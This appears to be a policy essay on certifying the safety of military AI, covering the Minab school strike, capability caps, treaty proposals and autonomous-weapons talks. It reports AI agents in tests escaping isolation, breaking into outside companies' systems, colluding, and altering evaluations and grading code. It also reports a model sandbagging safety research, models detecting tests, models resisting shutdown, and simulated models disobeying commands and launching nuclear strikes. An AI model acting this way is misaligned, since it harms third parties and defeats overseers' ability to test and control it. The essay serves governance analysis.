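On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. American officials have confirmed that AI helped process intelligence and identify potential targets in the campaign, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

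The Pentagon had still not released its findings on November 26, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case. Most of what the public has heard about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes the fullest account, a September Bloomberg investigation based partly on information from officials involved in the unreleased review.

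| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Video and satellite images of a Tomahawk missile; news reports of an initial US inquiry | Well supported, but not officially admitted |
| The building had looked like a school for years | Satellite images show a dividing wall by 2017 and playground markings in 2018 | Established |
| American databases still listed it as a military site | Unnamed officials, in several news reports | Probable |
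| An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the targeting staff never saw the note | Unnamed officials | Alleged |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the unreleased review | Alleged |
| Maven malfunctioned | None made public | Unsupported |

Bellingcat, an investigative group, did the image analysis, which appears in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). The unnamed officials deserve more caution because earlier sources contradicted each other. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who said the military had identified the building as a factory, and another who thought the intended target might have been a nearby arms depot.

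In Bloomberg's account, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Work that had once taken hours took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with Palantir's work said the company has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target. This was a sensible improvement, but it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective.

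Most of the staff who might have caught the error were gone. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

If Palantir is right, a safety certificate for Maven could have been accurate that morning. It might have stated that Maven combined the records it received and ranked the targets as its designers intended. But the records were wrong, and users believed the software performed a check that it did not. A certifier who examined only the software would have missed the danger. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify intelligence failures it did not create.

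The staff who chose the target seem to have been sincerely wrong, like the Japanese regulators before Fukushima. The analyst's note is closer to Sagan's cases, but nobody has alleged that anyone hid it. The analyst logged it in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

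The government's statements after the strike are harder to classify. In March, President Trump said that, in his opinion, Iran had done it. Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible. Trump's statement was a lie only if he knew this when he made it, and no public evidence establishes that he did. According to Airwars, by June the government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighboring military base.

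In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon has said that the investigation continues. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had said the public would not see it before the midterm elections on November 3 (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). An analyst quoted in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) alleged that the administration did not want to remind voters of the children's deaths.

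Concern about voters may well explain part of the delay, but the report was still secret three weeks after the election. Legal risk is another possible reason. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking without doing everything feasible to verify the target. The mission is not a court, but if a case reached one, an official American account of ignored warnings would be valuable evidence.

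Whatever the reason, silence has been enough, because the Pentagon has not had to certify that its targeting was safe.

### An AI company's understated risk

AI companies must also please customers, investors and regulators, and they publish more about their systems than armies do. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its AI. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and concluded in November that it understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

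This is evidence that a risk report can be too reassuring even when the company lets outsiders examine its internal data. It isn't evidence that the company lied, since the pace of research is hard to measure and may have changed quickly. The understatement also concerned capability, so it is more like undercounting the 400 drones than falsely claiming that they passed their jamming trials. That makes it weaker evidence about safety certificates than it first appears.

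METR could correct the report because it had seen internal data. Even then, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. A defense ministry could redact far more on grounds of national security, and the invented state's neighbor has no outside reviewer with access to the state's internal data.

Anthropic also had to answer to investors. Five days after METR's assessment, it stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings. That risk may not be why Anthropic made the statement, but no foreign ministry faces a similar one when it forwards a certificate.

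### When admitting faults pays

Some organizations do publish embarrassing failures. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, but Anthropic also called their behavior reckless. Keeping quiet would have been risky, because the victims might have found the intrusions in their own records.

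OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI had less reason to fear being found out, because its own monitors had mostly missed the problem and outsiders would have had trouble finding it. Publishing let other researchers look for the same fault and probably earned OpenAI some credit for honesty. It also did the company fairly little harm, because an enemy can't use the finding to defeat a weapon.

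Militaries have usually been less forthcoming, though not always. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation, published within weeks, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The finding was painful for the crew, but it protected the reputation of an expensive weapon system that the Navy was putting on many more ships. In 2021 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called an August drone strike in Kabul "righteous". The Pentagon admitted 19 days after the strike that it had killed ten civilians, but only after *The New York Times* had cast doubt on the official account.

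In most of these cases, someone else was likely to find out, or the admission protected something more valuable. Neither is true when a drone fails on a remote test range. If it veers toward a village and crashes in an empty field, the state can keep the failure secret, even though its neighbor needs to know about this kind of fault.

Still, a state becomes more believable when it admits to some faults, because an admission, unlike a spotless certificate, hurts the government's standing with voters and arms buyers. But the neighbor should remember the Vienna meeting and ask what the state has left out.

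### Which lie is worse for the neighbor?

If the two states go to war, the neighbor would much rather the other state had lied about safety than about restraint. Two hundred secret drones could decide a battle, while four hundred badly tested ones may miss their targets or attack their own side, which could help the neighbor.

In a tense peace, lying about safety may be more dangerous than lying about restraint, because it can lead a neighbor to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. Suppose that in a given month there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the state deliberately attacks with a drone across the border. If the drones are as safe as certified, there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental attack. If they are really untested, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100. Now a drone crosses the border and destroys a truck. A neighbor that believes the certificate will think it equally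 likely that the attack was deliberate or accidental. If it knew the drones were untested, it would put the chance of a deliberate attack at only about 9%.

In the spring of 2026, American forces nearly moved to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East, according to CNN's military sources, cited in TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. An AI-assisted intelligence report had falsely claimed that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons, and officials found the error shortly before the operation, according to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*. Had the operation gone ahead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the claim was a mistake or a pretext. If the United States had already certified such tools as safe, Beijing would have found a mistake harder to believe.

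In such a crisis, a government that had lied about its drones could still admit over the hotline that they were faulty, but one that believed its own certificate would insist that they could not have failed.

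## Can preventing loss of control be separated from limiting capability?

A state can promise safety without giving up military strength only if it can make its AI safer without making it weaker. This is usually possible with ordinary military AI, because a safer system is often a better weapon. It may not be possible with the most capable general-purpose AI, in which case promising safety also means promising restraint.

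### Safer drones, used more boldly

Suppose each of the invented state's 400 drones attacks one vehicle, and 80% of them pick a military truck. The state's engineers raise that to 95%. This improves safety because fewer drones will hit buses, but it also lets the force destroy 380 trucks instead of 320. Destroying 380 trucks would have taken 475 of the old drones, so the state has gained as much as if it had secretly built 75 more, while keeping to its ceiling of 400.

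The state therefore has good reason to do this kind of safety work, but its neighbor has little reason to help. Some other safety measures don't increase the number of trucks the force can destroy. For example, a call-off link lets operators stop a bad attack, and a record of every flight lets investigators explain one.

A state may also use a weapon more once it is safer. This is risk compensation, which American officials feared when they considered giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. Suppose a state's drones used to attack something by mistake on one in 100 patrols along a neighbor's border, and better testing has cut that to one in 500. If the general in charge raises the number of patrols from 10 a month to 100 because the drones are safer, mistaken attacks double, from one every ten months to one every five. The neighbor is then in more danger, even though the safety certificate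 is true. To work out how much danger, the neighbor would need to know the number of patrols, and a promise to keep that number down would be a restraint certificate.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe work out when risk compensation outweighs a safety improvement. In their model, two states race to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each round. In each round it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches the top level can deploy the technology without risk.

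If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. If there isn't, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity. Enmity is higher when the two states fear each other's victory more.

In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is a level ahead. What the two states do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it:

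- Above about 20%, both states wait. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader does not.
- Below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they can.

Suppose scientists reduce that risk from 21% to 16%. In the model, with the example's other settings unchanged, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Although each deployment is safer, the overall risk rises because two states that would have waited no longer do.

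If enmity is high enough, both states deploy their riskiest versions anyway, so making those versions safer reduces the danger. A partial safety advance may therefore be better shared with a bitter enemy than with a mild rival. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back results until the results would reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also make a less powerful version safer, to tempt states away from the more dangerous one. In one of the paper's examples, a partial advance in the safety of autonomous weapons might persuade governments to remove the human operator while serious risks remain.

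The model also shows that helping a rival catch up can either lower or raise the overall risk. A laggard with a decent chance of winning by cutting corners is dangerous, especially if it dreads losing. If it catches up, it can match its old performance with a version it understands better, so the overall risk may fall. But a laggard with almost no chance of winning has little reason to cut corners, and a little help could give it one.

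These results come from a theoretical model, not from data on how states have behaved. The model assumes that each state knows how far the other has got, which is doubtful for secret military software. It also assumes that both would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. This second assumption is plausible for a technology that could start a nuclear war, but it doesn't fit the drone force, because losing a war would be far worse for the state than hitting the wrong truck.

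### The point where a safety rule becomes a capability limit

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of work. A military might give such a system a goal, like finding weaknesses in an enemy's network, and let it plan and carry out the steps as an agent. Loss of control is a much greater worry with an agent like this than with a drone, and it creates a problem for certification:

1. Above some level of capability, no known method can assure that a system will stay under its operators' control.
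2. An honest certifier therefore can't certify control of any system above that level.
3. If armed forces may field only certified systems, a state that obeys the rule can't field anything above that level.

The rule effectively caps capability without mentioning it, because a state that ignores the rule can field a more powerful system than one that obeys it. Judged by what a state gives up by complying, this is a restraint rule, so states again have an incentive to lie. Cheating may even be easier than under the drone ceiling, where a state would have to hide 200 drones. Here, its Inspectorate only has to sign a statement that nobody could know to be true.

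The cap depends on the failure rate the Inspectorate can certify. If a system never escapes its operators' control in 3,000 realistic, independent trials, the Inspectorate can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, it would need about three million such trials without an escape. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for a drone that can destroy one truck, but probably not for an agent that could shut down a country's hospitals.

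The cap also depends on what the system can access. The same model might be easy to certify when it sorts supply requests on a sealed computer but impossible when it can run commands on an open network. Better methods of control would raise the cap, because the Inspectorate could then honestly certify more capable systems.

For demanding certificates, the best models have probably passed this level already. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. The worst behavior testers find shows only that a system can be at least that bad. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reaches a similar conclusion about military uses of advanced models. It describes simulations in which some of 12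 models, now outdated, disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Simulations with old models are weak evidence of how a new model would behave in a real command post, but the Inspectorate also lacks the strong evidence of good behavior it would need to certify it.

### Can rivals share safety methods and leave capability alone?

Many researchers think rivals can cooperate on safety without settling how capable anyone's AI may be. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus. The two companies compete for customers but share information on aviation safety, because a crash hurts them both. The document argues that, similarly, no country benefits when AI causes an accident.

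The best argument for this position is that it doesn't require anyone to solve the control problem first. If two states adopt the same good method for recording what their agents do, both are safer, even if neither can certify that its agents are safe. The states also don't have to agree on a limit, which could take years.

Cooperation can still help a rival in unwanted ways. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine four such dangers. Joint work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then compare four areas of research:

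| Area | Example | A danger of cooperating | How hard is it for rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about a data center's security | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country may bend the standard to suit itself | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | A partner may use them to build something harmful | Harder |
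| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests may reveal secrets or improve a rival's model | Harder |

Evaluations are harder to separate from capability work, partly because a tester has to get the best performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it could be. Testers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some of their products. Some training methods also improve both a model's safety and its performance. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training.

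The overlap may be greatest in research on controlling very capable systems. One approach uses weaker, more trusted AI to supervise stronger AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that developers could use such methods to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. This is another example of risk compensation, since better supervision may encourage a company or an army to use a system it would otherwise have avoided.

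The comparison with airliners is also incomplete because engineers and regulators already know how to show that an airliner is safe enough to carry passengers. If nobody knows how to show that an advanced agent will stay under control, rivals can share everything they know and still be unable to certify it. Sharing methods is worth doing, but it doesn't remove the cap.

### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, accepts the cap on capability and wants governments to enforce it openly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal starts from the claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, it would most likely lead to catastrophe. On this view, any certificate that such a system is safe would be false, and a country could truthfully certify only that it wasn't building one.

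In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning superintelligence and any work that materially advances toward it. The ban covers this work because nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, so a developer might create it by accident. The agreement would limit the number of calculations used to train a model, and governments would check compliance by tracking AI chips and what their owners use them for.

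A halt is easier for outsiders to verify than a safety rule, because they can count chips but can't measure control. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in processor that could produce verifiable records of how the chip has been used. Breaking a limit on training would require tampering with a large number of these chips, while breaking a rule on how people use a finished model might require tampering with only a few. That is a reason to limit training, even if the main worry is what armies do with the model afterward.

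The claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome is much stronger than the claim that nobody can assure control. An engineer who can't prove that a bridge is safe hasn't shown that it will fall. The weaker claim is enough to withhold certification, because an honest official can't sign without assurance. To justify a halt, one must also believe that disaster is fairly likely, or that it would be so terrible that even a small chance is too much. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that the methods fall short but doesn't call for a halt. It cites an assessment that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it, although evidence of the necessary abilities was growing.

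A halt would also bring back the usual difficulties of arms control. When the proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still conceded that the political will for a halt did not exist, and warned that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it would be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. To the objection that countries outside the treaty would race ahead, MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter them. This reply is more convincing if the country outside is small than if it is the United States or China, since a coalition without either of them would have far less control over the supply.

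The two rivals might accept a limit more readily if they got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. This bargain deliberately combines safety and restraint.

### Letting the tests decide

A third proposal would make further development depend on test results. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that sets a threshold for the computing power used in training. Any developer that wanted to cross it would face audits of its models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

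This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide now how capable AI may ever become. If researchers learn how to control more powerful systems, the limit loosens automatically. A state that believes its systems are safe can support the treaty because it expects them to pass.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold difference. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, and one pair of researchers thinks governments should revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months, a pace few treaties could match.

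The effect of the conditional treaty depends on who has to prove what. Some of the researchers in the review want the developer to prove that a model is safe. If no test can prove that, the auditors have to stop every model above the threshold, and the treaty works like MIRI's halt. If the auditors must instead prove that a model is dangerous, a worrying result may not be enough, since a model that answers difficult questions about biology can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Most models would then go ahead, and the treaty would amount to an exchange of test results. The conditional treaty is a real alternative only if the tests can tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

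Military systems would make this harder, because the auditors would need access that few armies would give. The invented state could have its own Inspectorate do the audits, but then the state that wanted the system would also decide whether it passed.

### What happened during the tests of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large number of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

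OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had got into its own research computers, where they changed an evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code. Mowshowitz quotes the disclosure in *AI #195* (November 2026).

Other companies besides OpenAI were affected. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reviewed the four break-ins by its own models. It had told the models they were in a simulation, and they gave too little weight to evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

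Other models have caused the opposite problem by correctly noticing a test. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, tested a Claude model that often said it was probably being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not reliably show how well the model's behavior matched its developers' intentions.

The companies had asked the agents in these tests to break into computers, so the tests are weak evidence of how a model that sorts supply requests would behave. But a military cyber unit would give its agents much the same task as the companies did. The incidents create four problems for a certificate that relies on tests.

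The most basic point is that the harm came before any certificate. A rule against fielding uncertified systems would not have stopped these break-ins, because nobody had fielded the agents for that purpose. If a military agent under test broke into a Chinese network, Beijing probably wouldn't care that the agent hadn't entered service. A safety certificate therefore has to cover how a state contains its tests. Above some level of capability, even testing may be too dangerous to certify.

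A system may also have a clean record only because it recognized that it was being tested. If it recognized 90% of the 3,000 clean trials as tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one, only the other 300 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. Those 300 can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100, but the Inspectorate would still report a limit of 1 in 1,000 because it wouldn't know which trials the system had recognized.

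Tests of one agent at a time may miss what a group will do. Even if each of 1,200 agents behaves well alone, the Inspectorate doesn't know what they will do once they can share discoveries. Armies plan to use AI agents and drones in large numbers, so this limit of testing matters more for armies than for most companies.

Finally, an agent that can access the grading code may be able to change its own grade. The Inspectorate would have to keep its records where the agent can't alter them, and check that this protection works.

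Several of the richest AI developers in the world failed to keep their systems inside a test. This doesn't prove MIRI right about superintelligence, since the agents caused no catastrophe, the companies regained control, and part of the cause at Anthropic was a misconfiguration that better procedures could have prevented. But a treaty that uses test results to determine what a state may build would need much better tests than these, and a defense ministry working in secret probably can't do better.

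### Which practices can stand alone?

A safety practice is separable from limiting capability if a state can adopt it and report on it honestly regardless of how capable its systems are. By this test, practices that record or respond to what a system does are mostly separable, but promises about what the system will do are not.

| Practice | What does it cost or change? | Separable from a capability limit? |
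|---|---|---|
| Keep logs that the system can't alter | Storage, and some secrets if the logs leak | Yes |
| Hold regular shutdown drills | A little time | Yes |
| Notify rivals of serious incidents | Embarrassment, and perhaps a clue to a weakness | Yes |
| Give each agent only the access it needs | Some speed and flexibility | Mostly |
| Contain tests | Slower and less realistic testing | Mostly |
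| Share ways to draw out a model's full abilities | A rival may use them to improve its own model | No |
| Train systems to follow instructions better | The systems become more useful | No |
| Use weaker AI to supervise stronger AI | A state may dare to field stronger systems | No |
| Field only systems whose control is assured | Every system beyond the reach of current methods | No, this is a limit |

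Logs are the foundation, because without them an investigator could not have worked out how many of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack. A state can keep logs without weakening its systems, and it needs them anyway to find out what went wrong. It doesn't have to show them to its neighbor. The Inspectorate could certify that the logs exist, where the state stores them and how long it keeps them.

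Shutdown drills are nearly as easy to separate from limits on capability. The Inspectorate might certify that in March operators gave 60 agents an unannounced order to stop, and all 60 stopped within 40 seconds. That record would be true however capable the agents were. But it would not show that they would stop in a war, because a capable agent might recognize a drill, and in some experiments AI systems have resisted being shut down. The certificate should therefore report the drill without claiming that operators can always stop the agents.

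Of these measures, incident notification requires the least from governments, because a government can report that it lost control of a system even if it does not know how to control it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes shared incident reporting as in the interest of all nations and companies, and compares it to aircraft manufacturers pooling their accident data. The planned alert channel between the United States and China would be a start, if the two governments can agree on what to report. But a notice comes only after something has gone wrong, so it is most useful for accidents that both countries survive.

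Limiting an agent's access is harder to classify. A supply-planning system is almost as useful without any connection to weapons. But an agent that defends a network needs wide access to be useful, and a rival that gives its own agent more access may respond faster to an attack. The more a military depends on what its agents can access, the more a limit on access resembles a limit on capability.

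These practices are worth having even though they don't assure control. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, many recent AI incidents were preventable with methods that developers already had, so wider use of known precautions could do a lot of good before anyone learns how to assure control. The danger is that a general will treat a certificate recording successful drills and complete logs as permission to field a stronger agent, when every statement in it could be true of a system that nobody knows how to control.

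## Do safety standards legitimize autonomous weapons?

An accurate safety certificate could do harm beyond making a general overconfident. Opponents of autonomous weapons fear that testing will lead governments and voters to accept machines that decide to kill.

### The case for a ban

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army fielded them. The next year Human Rights Watch helped launch the Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition of civil-society groups.

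Some of their arguments are practical. A machine may not recognize that a soldier is surrendering, and if it kills the wrong person, a court may be unable to hold anyone responsible. Others are moral. In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, so letting it choose whom to kill violates human dignity, however accurately it chooses. The campaign uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for treating people as data that software can sort and act on.

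If the moral argument is right, certification tests the wrong thing. The Inspectorate can report how often the invented state's drones recognized a surrendering soldier, but no trial can show whether a drone should be making that decision. If a member of parliament asks the defense minister whether a machine may decide to kill, the minister can reply that every drone passed its trials, and the debate will move on to how hard the trials were.

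Signing a safety certificate may also imply approval of the weapon. Critics of sharing locks for nuclear weapons had a similar fear, that American help would condone proliferation. This worry is easy to overstate, since rules on the treatment of prisoners don't endorse war. But armies tell their soldiers which weapons are lawful, and soldiers reasonably conclude that they may use those weapons.

The practical arguments cause the campaigners some difficulty here. If they object to a drone because it can't recognize a surrender, engineers may be able to fix that, and a certificate would be a good way to show that they had. The campaigners would then have only the moral argument for refusing the drone.

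### Would tested weapons kill fewer civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed a target. It doesn't panic or want revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

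Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and block any that broke them. In his view, robots would have to do better than soldiers in a few narrow roles, but would not have to be perfect. He later favored a moratorium on the weapons until they could meet that standard.

If Arkin is right, a ban would lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose soldiers who attack 400 vehicles hit eight civilian ones by mistake, and well-tested drones would hit four. A state that refused to use the drones on principle would hit four more civilian vehicles than it had to.

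Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a leading campaigner, replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that nobody had built the robots Arkin described. A sensor may detect a person, but the law requires an attacker to decide whether that person is a civilian, and the law does not define "civilian" precisely enough to program. Sharkey describes American marines in Iraq who were about to shoot some insurgents in an alley when they noticed the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let the funeral pass.

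Part of this reply is out of date, because image recognition has improved enormously since 2012 and current AI models can recognize a coffin. But the marines also decided not to shoot people whom they probably had a legal right to shoot. An engineer could add a rule about funerals, though the next hard case would involve something else. A general-purpose model might handle such cases sensibly, but an army would need good evidence that the model did so reliably, and tests of the most capable models can't yet provide that evidence.

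Arkin's comparison also treats errors as independent. Eight soldiers who each hit a bus have probably made eight different mistakes, but all 400 drones run the same software, so an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one may be able to fool the whole force on the same day. A certificate that gave only the average error rate would omit this risk.

### What the major powers will accept

Supporters and opponents of a ban agree that autonomous weapons are already in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls them "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Supporters of standards take this as a reason to start with testing, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states with the most advanced weapons are the least likely to join a ban.

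The 日本時事新聞 news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) summarizes the position the United States took in a November 4 working paper. The United States wants a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. Like Arkin, the United States believes that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and it sees no proven need for new legal limits.

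Russia took a similar view in September at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they can reduce harm, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep them under human control. On this view, Russia would set its own standard for certifying that a weapon is under human control.

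China's position is less clear. At the same meeting, its delegate supported developing rules by consensus but did not say what they should be. In a 2022 working paper, China had suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon would count as unacceptable only if it had all of five features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can teach itself to exceed its makers' expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

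All three governments accepted a text on human control and reducing risk in September 2026. That supports the case for standards, but agreeing was easy because the text does not bind anyone.

### A treaty with two tiers

The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. It would regulate the rest by limiting what they attack, where, and for how long, and by requiring that people be able to supervise them and step in.

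The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might use them and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

The ICRC wants to restrict the autonomous weapons that remain legal to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The invented state's drones attack military trucks, so they could stay in service. But if the enemy moved its soldiers by bus, the drones could not attack the buses. Following the rule would put the state at a disadvantage against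 any neighbor that ignored it, so the rule is a restraint, whatever its effect on safety.

Governments have discussed these ideas under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that covers different kinds of weapons in separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a rule. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement, and it adopted them on September 4, 2026. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and the ICRC's comments on a July 2026 draft show what changed.

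| Rule | What happened to it? | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons with unpredictable effects | In both drafts, but not in the final text, according to the ICRC | Mostly safety, unless nobody can predict the most capable systems |
| Ban weapons that target people | Not agreed | Restraint |
| Attack only military objects | In the December 2025 draft, gone by July 2026 | Restraint |
| Limit the area, duration and types of target | Agreed, with each state judging what is appropriate | Depends on who sets the limit |
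| Be able to stop or disable the weapon | Agreed, where feasible | Mostly safety |
| Test in realistic conditions | In both drafts | Safety |
| Guard against biased data and too much trust in the machine | Agreed | Safety |

The clearest restraints failed, so the talks produced standards without the bans that were supposed to accompany them. This is what the campaigners feared, and it also fits the idea that rivals can agree on safety more easily than on limits. Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

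The December draft called for testing weapons with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The July draft, as the ICRC describes it, also required that a weapon identify, select and attack targets with adequate predictability and reliability. The chair told the September meeting that the final text has measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and that these rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's likely effects. The experts agreed that armed forces should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and that responsibility can't pass to a machine.

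The December draft contained little on reporting. It encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security, and called for them to investigate possible violations through "internal mechanisms". It had no provision for states to share test results with one another.

A certifier would have trouble even with the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The experts describe it as weapons and technology operating together that can find and kill a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that in a network, a different sensor or analysis program may contribute to each attack, so it isn't always possible to say in advance what makes up the weapon. The Inspectorate could certify a drone without examining the distant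 radar used to direct its search.

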